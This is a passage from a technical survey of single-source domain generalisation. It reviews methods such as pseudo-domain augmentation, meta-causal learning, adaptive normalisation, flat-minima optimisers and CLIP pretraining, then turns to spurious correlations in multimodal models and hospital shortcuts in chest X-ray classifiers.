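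Enomoto then compared pseudo-domains with real ones, using the same number of original images for each. One model trained on $n$ images from a single domain, plus their altered copies, and the other on $n/3$ images from each of three domains. More data consistently improved accuracy with real domains but not with pseudo-domains, where accuracy also depended heavily on the source domain. Pseudo-domains made from some sources gave higher accuracy than the three real domains, and Enomoto suggests that well-designed pseudo-domains could be more effective than collecting real ones. But identifying those sources requires target data, and a hospital with one set of scans has no other source to choose.

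### What an invariance penalty can remove

Over pseudo-domains, an invariance penalty such as IRM's can act only on variation that the transformations create. Suppose a transformation $T$ leaves a feature $\phi$ unchanged, so that $\phi(T(x))=\phi(x)$. Since $T$ also keeps the label,

$$P(\phi(T(X)),\,Y)=P(\phi(X),\,Y).$$

The penalty does not discourage the model from using a feature that has the same relation to the label in the source and the pseudo-domain, even if the feature is spurious.

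The table shows what different transformations would do to the source in which shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%.

| Transformation | Shape agrees in the pseudo-domain | Colour agrees in the pseudo-domain | Feature that IRM rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts of position | 75% | 85% | Neither |
| Random recolouring | 75% | 50% | Colour |
| Warping that gives half the digits a random shape | 62.5% | 85% | Shape |

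The last row shows that a badly chosen transformation can make the penalty remove the core feature. Adding more transformations is not a safe fix. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that, for real domains, each extra domain shrinks the set of features that count as invariant, which can discard useful features that only some domains share.

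### Meta-causal learning

Several methods promise something stronger, which is to find the causes of a shift or the causal features of an image. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-causal Learning for Single Domain Generalization*, propose a procedure with three parts:

- **Simulate a shift.** Apply a random combination of edits to each source image. The list has 16 edits, twelve photometric ones, such as brightness and noise, and four geometric ones, such as rotation.
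- **Analyse its causes.** Apply each edit $k$ to the altered image $x^a$ at several strengths $s$, and measure how much the prediction changes on average:

$$e_k=C(F(x^a))-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}C\big(F(G_k(x^a;s))\big),$$

where $F$ is the backbone, $C$ the classifier, $G_k$ the edit and $m$ the number of strengths.
- **Reduce the shift.** A small network converts the effects $e_k$ into weights $\omega_k$ that sum to 1. The new features are $\sum_k\omega_kA_k(F(x^a))$, where each $A_k$ is a learned mapping meant to undo one edit. Training pulls these features towards those of the unaltered image.

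The network repeats the last two parts for every target image. In Chen and colleagues' example of CIFAR-10 photographs with added Gaussian noise, the noise edit had the largest weight, and that weight grew with the severity of the noise. This suggests that the network can recognise a shift that is on its list of edits.

The effect $e_k$ is causal only in the sense that it measures how an edit changes the network's output, which can be checked by making the edit. It does not measure whether the edited property influences the label in the world. Chen and colleagues assume in their causal diagram that none of the 16 properties influences the class. For digits, they drop rotation and flipping because these can turn one digit into another, a decision based on knowledge of digits rather than on the causal analysis.

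### Splitting features into causal and non-causal halves

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-inspired Latent Feature Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization*, start from the same 16 edits but work mainly on features. They split the backbone's output into a "causal" half $f_c$ and a "non-causal" half $f_b$, and train a shared classifier $H$ with the loss

$$-\log H(f_c)_y+\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{uniform}\,\|\,H(f_b)\big).$$

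The first term trains the model to predict the source label $y$ from the causal half, and the second trains it to give every class the same probability when it uses the non-causal half. Another term pushes the two halves to be orthogonal.

The method then learns how features change between an image and its edited copy, and between two images of the same class. It samples new changes of both types that keep $f_c$ nearly fixed but move $f_b$ further. Finally, it combines causal halves with shuffled non-causal halves and trains the network to predict the label from each combination.

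The loss above cannot separate core from spurious features, because a spurious feature also predicts the label in the source. Colour in the coloured digits would satisfy the first term and violate the second, so it would end up in the causal half. Xu and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises houses by the trees around them. If most houses in the source have trees nearby, trees predict the label, and none of the 16 edits removes a tree. Their heat maps show their network responding to the object where other networks respond to its surroundings, but these maps cover only a few images.

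Edits can push a spurious feature out of the causal half. If an edit changes colour, then keeping $f_c$ stable across the edit favours features that ignore colour. The assumption is therefore again that the edits alter only spurious features. The ablations of both methods on PACS, with a ResNet-18, show how much the edits contribute:

| Version | Meta-causal learning | Latent feature augmentation |
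|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 55.0% | 60.7% |
| With the 16 edits | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| Full method | 69.9% | 72.5% |

The edits supply 12.4 of the 14.9 points that meta-causal learning gains, and 6.5 of the 11.8 points that latent augmentation gains. In meta-causal learning, pulling the features of edited images towards those of the originals lowered accuracy to 63.4% without the analysis of effects, but improved it with the analysis. Chen and colleagues did not test whether weights computed directly from the image's features would work equally well. This matters in practice because the analysis needs many extra predictions. Xu and colleagues measured 27 milliseconds per image for meta-causal learning and 2 milliseconds for their own method.

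Both methods also depend on a long list of edits. Meta-causal learning scored 60.1% with only the four geometric edits and averaged 62.5% with four randomly chosen photometric ones. Xu and colleagues report that their method also lost accuracy with fewer edits, although less than meta-causal learning did.

### Bi-level optimisation

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, published in April 2026, makes no causal claim. Its method, BiSDG, creates five pseudo-domains from fixed groups of three edits, covering colour, geometry, degraded lighting, texture, and scale. A separate network, the prompt encoder, reads the features of a whole batch and outputs a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which adjust each image's features $z$:

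$$\tilde z=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the batch's mean and spread, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The classifier uses both $z$ and $\tilde z$.

Training solves one optimisation problem inside another. If $\omega$ stands for the encoder's weights and $\Theta$ for all the others, the problem is

$$\min_\omega L_{\text{out}}\big(\omega,\Theta^*(\omega)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\Theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\Theta L_{\text{in}}(\Theta,\omega).$$

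The inner loss uses the original source images and penalises predictions that change under small adversarial changes to an image. The outer loss is the classification loss on the five pseudo-domains. The encoder therefore learns adjustments that help a source-trained classifier classify the edited images. Solving the inner problem fully at each step would take too long, so the method takes one gradient step and estimates how the result depends on $\omega$.

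BiSDG averaged 82.7% on Digits and 65.3% on PACS. The PACS figure uses only photographs as the source, a setting in which meta-causal learning scored 59.6% and latent augmentation 63.7%. It is not comparable with those methods' overall averages in the table above. The Digits average fell to 79.2% without the adversarial penalty and to 81.2% without the standardisation by $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Both ablations keep the bi-level structure, so they do not test whether it works better than training everything together on the same pseudo-domains.

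The encoder summarises a batch, so it presumably needs several target images from the same domain at test time. A clinic that classifies one scan at a time could not provide them.

### Adaptive normalisation

Another way to limit what a network can use is to change its normalisation layers. These subtract a mean from each feature channel, divide by a spread, and rescale the result. At test time, batch normalisation, the usual version, uses the mean and spread estimated from the source data. If a channel has mean 2 and spread 1 in the source but mean 0 in darker target images, its normalised values will centre on $-2$ instead of 0, and later layers will receive inputs unlike those in training. Instance normalisation avoids this by computing the mean and spread from each image separately.

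Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Adaptive Normalization for Single Domain Generalization*, go further with ASR-Norm, in which small networks predict the values to use from each image's own statistics. For the mean, this gives

$$\mu'=\lambda f(\mu)+(1-\lambda)\mu,$$

where $\mu$ holds the image's channel means and $f$ is the small network. The share $\lambda$ starts near zero and changes during training. Similar networks set the spread and the final rescaling.

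This design assumes that overall image statistics, such as brightness, contrast and tint, depend on the domain and not the class. It can correct for a scanner that darkens every image, but it has no particular effect on a spurious feature such as a tree beside a house.

| Normalisation, with the original adversarial augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | Clean CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 75.7% | 95.4% |
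| Instance | 83.5% | 94.6% |
| ASR-Norm | 86.0% | 94.6% |

Instance normalisation, which requires no extra learning, accounts for 7.8 of the 10.3 points gained on the corrupted photographs. Both alternatives lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 0.8 points. On PACS, Fan and colleagues combined ASR-Norm with a method that switches off the most influential features during training, and average accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.1%. With photographs as the source domain, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 54.6%. On Digits, the gain over an augmentation method that searches for difficult transformations was only 1.6 points.

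### Avoiding what an ordinary classifier uses

The methods above suit images, but a change of style or brightness has no direct counterpart in text. Qu, Pan and colleagues, in *Modality-Agnostic Debiasing for Single Domain Generalization*, therefore propose a method, MAD, that needs no edits. It attaches two classifiers to one backbone:

1. For the first few epochs, train only the "biased" classifier to predict the labels. It has several heads for each class, and an example's score for a class is the highest among them, so each head can specialise in a different cue.
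2. Meanwhile, push the weights of the "general" classifier to be at right angles to the biased classifier's weights for the same class.
3. Then train both classifiers to predict the labels, and keep the right-angle penalty.
4. At test time, use only the general classifier.

Like learning from failure and EIIL, MAD assumes that ordinary training relies mostly on spurious features. In the two-feature example, where the core feature is $y$ and the spurious one is $3y$, a biased classifier with weights $(0,1)$ would push the general classifier towards $(1,0)$, which works in the target domain. If the biased classifier learned the core feature first, it would push the general classifier towards the spurious one.

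The usual outcome lies between these extremes. Ordinary training converges to the direction $(0.1,\,0.3)$. Weights at right angles to it, such as $(0.3,\,-0.1)$, give a source example at $(1,3)$ a score of $0.3-0.3=0$, so the general classifier would be useless. MAD can avoid this because its penalty is not a strict constraint and the backbone can learn new features.

The gains are modest but extend beyond images:

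| Task | ERM | ERM with MAD |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| VLCS | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Objects as 3D point clouds | 34.6% | 37.9% |
| Product reviews | 73.2% | 74.6% |

On the point clouds, two augmentation methods designed for image styles scored below ERM, and adding MAD lifted both above it. MAD does not help with every source. When Qu and colleagues trained on the photographs of PACS, adding MAD to ERM lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 32.3%. Most of the gain on VLCS came from one source, LabelMe, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 68.0%.

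### Flat minima

Some optimisers look for a flat minimum, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. *SWAD* (2021) gave an early theoretical argument that flat minima help in multi-source domain generalisation. *Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates* (2023) argues that, because a shift in the inputs is equivalent to a change in the weights, a network whose loss stays low when its weights change should also work on a new domain.

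The two-feature example shows where this can break down. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, changing an input from $x$ to $x+\delta$ has the same effect on the score as changing the weights by

$$\epsilon=\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\|x\|^2}\,x.$$

With $w=(0.1,\,0.3)$ and an input that moves from $(1,3)$ to $(1,-3)$, the weight change $\epsilon$ is $(-0.18,\,-0.54)$. It is 1.8 times as long as $w$, far larger than the changes a search for flatness near $w$ would cover.

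Flatness on the source also does not favour the core feature here. The weights $(0.1,\,0.3)$ and $(1,0)$ both give every source example a score of 1, and a weight change of length $\rho$ can lower that score by at most $\rho\sqrt{10}$ in either case. They are therefore equally flat, but only $(1,0)$ works in the target.

Shin, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization*, identify the general problem in an existing bound, which has the form

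$$R^T(\theta)\le\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\hat R^S(\theta+\epsilon)+D(P^S,P^T)+h\!\left(\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\rho^2}\right).$$

Here $\hat R^S$ is the average loss on the source data, $D$ measures the difference between the domains, and $h$ is an increasing function. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the best-known optimiser of this type, reduces the first term and controls the size of the weights, but cannot reduce $D$.

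UDIM also alters the source images, moving each one in the direction that most increases the combination of the loss and the size of its gradient with respect to the weights. It then trains the network so that the loss is flat around the altered images as well as the originals, and so that gradients vary by similar amounts on both.

Shin and colleagues derive a new bound that replaces $D$ with the largest difference in loss between the source and any other domain. They argue that training can reduce every term in this bound. Nobody can measure that difference on unseen domains, so UDIM estimates it from altered source images, on the assumption that other domains lie within a limited distance of the source. This assumption is close to the one behind distributionally robust optimisation and is open to the same doubts about new styles and incorrect labels.

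On PACS with one source, SAM averaged 64.8%, about the same as M-ADA's 65.1% in the same experiments. Adding UDIM to SAM raised the average to 74.7%, with the largest gain for photographs, from 46.7% to 67.4%. With three sources, UDIM raised SAM's average by only 2.8 points. M-ADA also alters images, so UDIM's advantage over M-ADA probably comes from combining changes to the images with changes to the weights.

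### Balancing the updates

Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, change only the optimiser. They start from the one-step generalisation ratio, which divides the expected fall in test loss after one training step by the fall in training loss. A weight contributes more to this ratio if its gradient is consistent across samples, which they measure by the signal-to-noise ratio $r_j=g_j^2/\rho_j^2$, where $g_j$ is the gradient for weight $j$ and $\rho_j^2$ its variance. Their optimiser, GENIE, multiplies each gradient by

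$$p_j=\frac{r_j+1/n}{\mathbb E[g_j^2]},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples. The aim is to stop a few weights from dominating training. GENIE also adds noise to the updates and skips some of them at random. Cho and colleagues state as a conjecture that contributions spread evenly across the weights lead to better generalisation.

The "test" data in this ratio come from the same distribution as the training data, so a high ratio does not by itself imply success in a new domain. GENIE requires the assumption that the weights that dominate training carry the spurious features.

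GENIE can counteract a spurious feature that dominates through its scale, but not one that is more reliable in the source than the stable feature. Suppose a linear classifier at the start of training has two features of equal size, with colour (spurious) agreeing with the label 85% of the time and shape (stable) 75%. Their signal-to-noise ratios are $0.7^2/0.51\approx0.96$ for colour and $0.5^2/0.75\approx0.33$ for shape. Colour contributes about twice as much as shape to the fall in loss under ordinary gradient descent, and about 2.9 times as much under GENIE's formula. If colour's values were three times as large, this ratio would rise to about 18 under gradient descent but stay at about 2.9 under GENIE.

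The next table compares optimisers for training a ResNet-50 on a single source domain. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of examples at each step, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight.

| Optimiser | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 49.5% | 60.4% | 45.9% | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| Adam | 64.3% | 56.2% | 50.7% | 33.5% | 51.2% |
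| SAM | 57.7% | 66.7% | 59.2% | 26.8% | 52.6% |
| GENIE | 69.5% | 69.9% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 58.5% |

GENIE uses no pseudo-domains, and its average is 7.3 points above Adam's and 5.9 above SAM's. SAM does worse than Adam on PACS and TerraIncognita, so flatness alone gives no reliable advantage here either. SGD may have needed more training steps. In Cho and colleagues' multi-source tests, SGD's accuracy on Office-Home rose from 51.3% after 5,000 steps to 63.9% after 15,000, while GENIE reached 70% after 5,000.

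Cho and colleagues also combined the optimisers with CORAL, a multi-source algorithm that matches feature statistics between domains. With only one source domain, CORAL has nothing to match, so its penalty should be zero. Adding it left every score unchanged with Adam and SGD, but changed GENIE's scores by up to 2.2 points on individual datasets. Differences of that size may therefore reflect only chance or other details of training.

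## What broad pretraining contributes

CLIP backbones, pretrained on hundreds of millions of images, often do well on sketches and paintings, even without labelled data from any source domain. One explanation is that varied training images produce features that still work in unseen domains. Another is that the web data already contain the target domains, as does the training data of pretrained image generators.

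### How CLIP classifies without source data

CLIP has an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$, which turn images and captions into vectors of the same length. Pretraining moves the vector for each image towards the vector for its own caption and away from those for other captions. To classify an image $x$, the user writes a caption $t_c$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

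$$s(x,t_c)=\frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(t_c)}{\|f_I(x)\|\,\|f_T(t_c)\|}.$$

This is zero-shot classification. It involves no source training, so its accuracy on sketches comes from pretraining alone.

The benefit of pretraining depends on the type of shift. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) measures this benefit by effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds the accuracy predicted from its performance on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The prediction is based on 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. Among 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, some far exceeded the prediction on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the ImageNet classes. None exceeded it by more than 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs, although the largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two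 billion image–caption pairs. Exposure to sketches on the web would produce this pattern, but other causes might too.

### Removing the images most like the test set

CLIP might be accurate because its training data contains near copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near duplicates in the web dataset LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close counterpart in the web data and up to 69% on those with duplicates.

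To test whether this explains CLIP's performance, they thinned LAION to about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every web image $x$ that was closer to some test sketch $t$ than any ImageNet training image $z$ was:

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z),$$

where $s$ now compares two image vectors. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. CLIP trained from scratch on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score about 14%. Near copies therefore explain about 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP beat that figure. But deleting a sketch of a dog left sketches of other animals in the training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out.

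### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

In a follow-up, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole domain. They use "rendition" for sketches, paintings, clipart and other images with flat or simplified textures, and "natural" for images that keep fine texture. They built their datasets in four steps:

1. Label 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous.
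2. Train classifiers on 13,000 of them, and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images selected for a domain really belong to it.
3. Apply the classifiers to the thinned LAION collection. This gave 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions, and left out the rest.
4. Clean the test sets with the same classifiers.

The test sets needed cleaning because some images were in the wrong domain. In hand-labelled samples of 1,000 images, 111 from DomainNet's "real" domain were renditions and 101 from its painting domain were natural images. A classifier trained only on the "real" domain has therefore also been trained on some drawings.

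The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on different datasets of 57 million images. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
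| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. Its accuracy on natural images was slightly higher than when it was trained on random LAION images, so the filtering had not made the model worse overall. The relative loss on renditions was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs would not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the object classes in the natural and rendition sets, so part of the difference could come from the objects shown rather than the style of the images.

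Natural images did help a little. Models that had seen more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A small share of renditions was enough, since the random LAION sample, with only an estimated 8–14% clear renditions, did almost as well as the mixtures.

The two studies are compatible. When the group applied its new classifiers to the pruned data from the 2023 experiment, it found that the data still contained at least 11 million renditions. CLIP can recognise a sketch without having been trained on a similar sketch of the same object, but it does much worse if its training data contains hardly any renditions. So a CLIP backbone fine-tuned on photographs has already had something close to multi-source training.

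### Controlled mixtures of domains

The LAION experiments treat all renditions as one domain. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) distinguished between types of rendition by training small CLIP models on different mixtures of captioned ImageNet photographs and DomainNet images. They tested each model on 15 classes, including bananas, lions and tractors, but let it choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. For each test domain, they kept the training sets similar in size.

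The columns below are the test domains, and each figure is an average over three runs. Quickdraw contains very simple doodles. "Partial" means training included the test domain, but only its other 330 classes.

| Training data | Clipart | Infograph | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Natural and all other domains | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
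| Natural and partial test domain | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Natural, other domains and partial test domain | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| The same, with the 15 test classes included | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

Adding other domains to the training data raised accuracy by 10.6 points on unseen sketches and 7.1 points on unseen clipart, but did not raise it on paintings. So CLIP can generalise to a domain missing from its training data, though its accuracy stays well below that of a model that has seen the test classes in that domain.

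It also matters which domains are added. When Kempf and colleagues added domains one at a time, clipart and paintings raised accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and quickdraw had little effect or slightly lowered it. Sketches were the most useful addition for clipart.

Results on Quickdraw, a dataset of doodles, show that generalisation can fail even with varied training data. A model whose training data included doodles of 330 classes scored 50.7% on new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% on doodles of 15 classes it had not been trained on in that style. Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the failure came from captions that named the style, such as "a doodle of a lion". Replacing these with neutral captions brought the final image vectors for doodles closer to those for other domains, but accuracy on the 15 classes fell to 0.7%. Inside the network, doodles still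 shared fewer of the important neurons with other domains. If the network processes doodles separately, learning to recognise lions in photographs does little to help it recognise doodled lions.

### When partial exposure does harm

Training on some classes from the test domain often gave worse results than leaving that domain out. When the base training data contained only natural images, adding clipart of the other 330 classes lowered accuracy on the 15 test classes from 20.3% to 17.1%. When the base also included the other domains, adding sketches of only some classes lowered accuracy on sketches from 30.1% to 28.1%.

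A likely reason is a spurious correlation between style and class. Every sketch in training belongs to one of the 330 classes, so the model can learn to treat the sketched style as evidence against classes it never saw sketched, such as banana or lion. Kempf and colleagues tested this by replacing the training sketches with sketches of ImageNet classes that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the unseen sketches rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, compared with 30.1% for the model that had seen no sketches. Without the other domains, it rose from 19.2% to 27.1%.

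Partial exposure did not lower accuracy in every setting. With a base of roughly 10 million web images, which already contained many sketches, it lowered accuracy on sketches from 48.3% to 41.7% when no other domains were added. When other domains were added, it made almost no difference (51.2% without partial exposure and 51.7% with it).

Kempf and colleagues use their result to reinterpret the 2023 pruning experiment. Pruning removed sketches close to the test images but left many others, so the remaining data resembled Kempf and colleagues' own training sets, which included sketches of unrelated classes. CLIP may have kept most of its accuracy by combining what it learned about objects from photographs with what it learned about sketching from the remaining sketches. They say further analysis is needed to rule out other explanations.

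### What source training adds

If pretraining supplies most of the useful features, methods that fine-tune on source data may add little. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examined this in the multi-source setting. Before fine-tuning, they computed the cosine similarity between each target image and the caption for its correct class. This alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M did. Accuracy was almost zero for the worst-aligned images and nearly perfect for the best-aligned ones.

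Teterwak and colleagues then split five benchmarks into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. On the well-aligned images, recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the target domain itself. On the poorly aligned ones, every method did badly, and CLIPood, a recent method, scored slightly below a combination of older ones. They make no assumption about why an image is poorly aligned, so the split does not separate unfamiliar domains from images that are hard for other reasons. The results still suggest that much of the progress on these benchmarks comes from preserving what the backbone learned in pretraining.

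### What fine-tuning on one domain can destroy

Source training can also damage a pretrained model. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, used eight datasets related to ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and photographs from unusual viewpoints. They fine-tuned a model on one dataset and measured the average change in accuracy on the other seven:

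$$RI_i=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\ne i}\big(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\big),$$

where $A_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on dataset $j$ after fine-tuning on dataset $i$, and $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the accuracy before.

A transformer pretrained only on ImageNet gained an average of 1.3 points across the eight fine-tuning datasets. The change ranged from a loss of 4.0 points after fine-tuning on deliberately difficult photographs to a gain of 5.9 after fine-tuning on corrupted ones. Three of the datasets are altered versions of ImageNet photographs, so some gains may come from training on the same pictures twice.

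The same transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images was much more accurate at the start, scoring 55.4% on ImageNet-Sketch against 28.0%. But fine-tuning it on small datasets reduced its accuracy on other data so much that it fell below models pretrained on less data. Hwang and colleagues saw this collapse in CLIP models pretrained on 400 million or more images, but not in one pretrained on 100 million or in models pretrained on class labels.

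Changing less of the pretrained model helps. For the LAION model, training only the last layer worked best. For the ImageNet model, averaging the original weights with those of three fine-tuned versions raised the mean gain from 1.3 to 3.9 points. A hospital with a few hundred scans might therefore do better to leave most of a large backbone unchanged, although these experiments did not include medical images.

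### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in text, have raised benchmark scores sharply. In *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned InternVL3, an open model of this type, on one domain of Office-Home at a time. The two-billion-parameter version averaged 89.4% on the other three domains, while PAPT, the best earlier method in their comparison, averaged 62.0%.

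Their method trains the model to name the class directly and also to write out a chain of reasoning that leads to it. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, writes the first chains without seeing the correct label. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a chain of $T$ tokens $r_1,\dots,r_T$, the loss is

$$-\log p(y\mid x,q_{\text{class}})-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t\mid r_{<t},x,q_{\text{reason}}),$$

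where the two $q$'s are the instructions for each task. The model then writes its own chains, keeps those that reach the correct label and trains on them, for three rounds.

The reasoning probably accounts for little of the 27-point lead. The single-source comparison does not include InternVL3 fine-tuned on labels alone, but the multi-source experiments on Office-Home do:

| Model | Office-Home | TerraIncognita |
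|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 90.1% | 60.5% |
| InternVL3-8B, no fine-tuning | 85.1% | 46.8% |
| InternVL3-8B, labels only | 89.4% | 66.7% |
| InternVL3-8B, reasoning only | 88.8% | 64.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, full method | 91.7% | 70.7% |
| InternVL3-2B, labels only | 89.2% | 66.5% |
| InternVL3-2B, full method | 91.1% | 70.9% |

On Office-Home, the full method scores about 2 points higher than fine-tuning on labels alone, and GPT-4o scores 90.1% with no source training. The number of source domains also matters little for the smaller model, which scored 91.1% with three and 89.4% with one. With the same reduction, CORAL, an older multi-source algorithm, fell from 68.7% to 54.5%.

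Fine-tuning on labelled source data raised the larger model's accuracy by 20 points on TerraIncognita's wildlife-camera photographs, compared with 4 points on Office-Home. Web data presumably contain many drawings and product photos of household objects but fewer dark, blurred images of animals. Xu and colleagues report no single-source results for TerraIncognita, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the model were fine-tuned on images from one camera location.

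### Many kinds of spurious correlation

Multimodal models still use unreliable cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 kinds of spurious correlation, such as an umbrella that makes a model answer "rainy" when the sun is visibly shining. They started from 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a spurious feature might explain. The researchers generated images with and without that feature, and kept a case only if adding the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 points. Each of the 124 kinds has one real image and ten generated ones.

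None of the 15 models tested, the newest from 2025, beat random guessing on the real images. The best scored 37.9%, against 40.7% for guessing, although the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Every question was one that GPT-4o had already got wrong, so the results exaggerate the problem, especially for GPT-4o. The generated images are a somewhat fairer test, and the best model scored 51.5% on them. Warning the models about spurious features helped, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the real images from 16.1% to 41.9%.

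Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on about 70% of the kinds and tested them on unseen kinds. In the table, "misleading" images contain a spurious feature that points to a wrong answer.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen kinds | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, unseen kinds | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary images | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
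| Real misleading images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated misleading images roughly doubled accuracy on kinds of misleading image not seen in training, but lowered Llama's score on ordinary questions by 16.6 points and Qwen's by 14.0. Each test of unseen kinds used only about 25 real images, so the exact gains are uncertain. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues found that as the training set included more kinds, both models did better on unseen kinds and worse on ordinary questions.

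Yang and colleagues suggest that the models depend on shortcuts for some of their ordinary accuracy. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut during fine-tuning. In every misleading image, the most prominent cue points to the wrong answer, so a model can do well in training by rejecting that answer. This rule also works on unseen kinds of misleading image, but it fails on ordinary images, where the cue is usually right. The results for mixed training fit this explanation, since adding ordinary images restored about half of the lost accuracy while keeping most of the gain.

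## Medical scans and road scenes

Researchers have studied single-source training most in medical imaging and driving. In medicine, cost and privacy often limit a dataset to one hospital, and in driving, clear daytime footage is easier to collect than footage of rainy nights.

### Classifiers that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how easily a medical classifier can learn where an image came from in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on different hospitals' images and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing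 gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai classifiers each did worse on the other institution's images. Their drops in performance on the Indiana X-rays were not statistically significant, but only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

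On a pooled test set from NIH and Mount Sinai, the classifier trained on both had an AUC of 0.931, far higher than on either hospital alone. This was because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the positive images and only 20% of the negative ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the X-rays showed, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could rank images this way, because another network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of images from each.

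To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When they made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC rose on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. The same problem can arise within a single hospital, because departments treat different patients and networks could also identify which department had taken a Mount Sinai X-ray.

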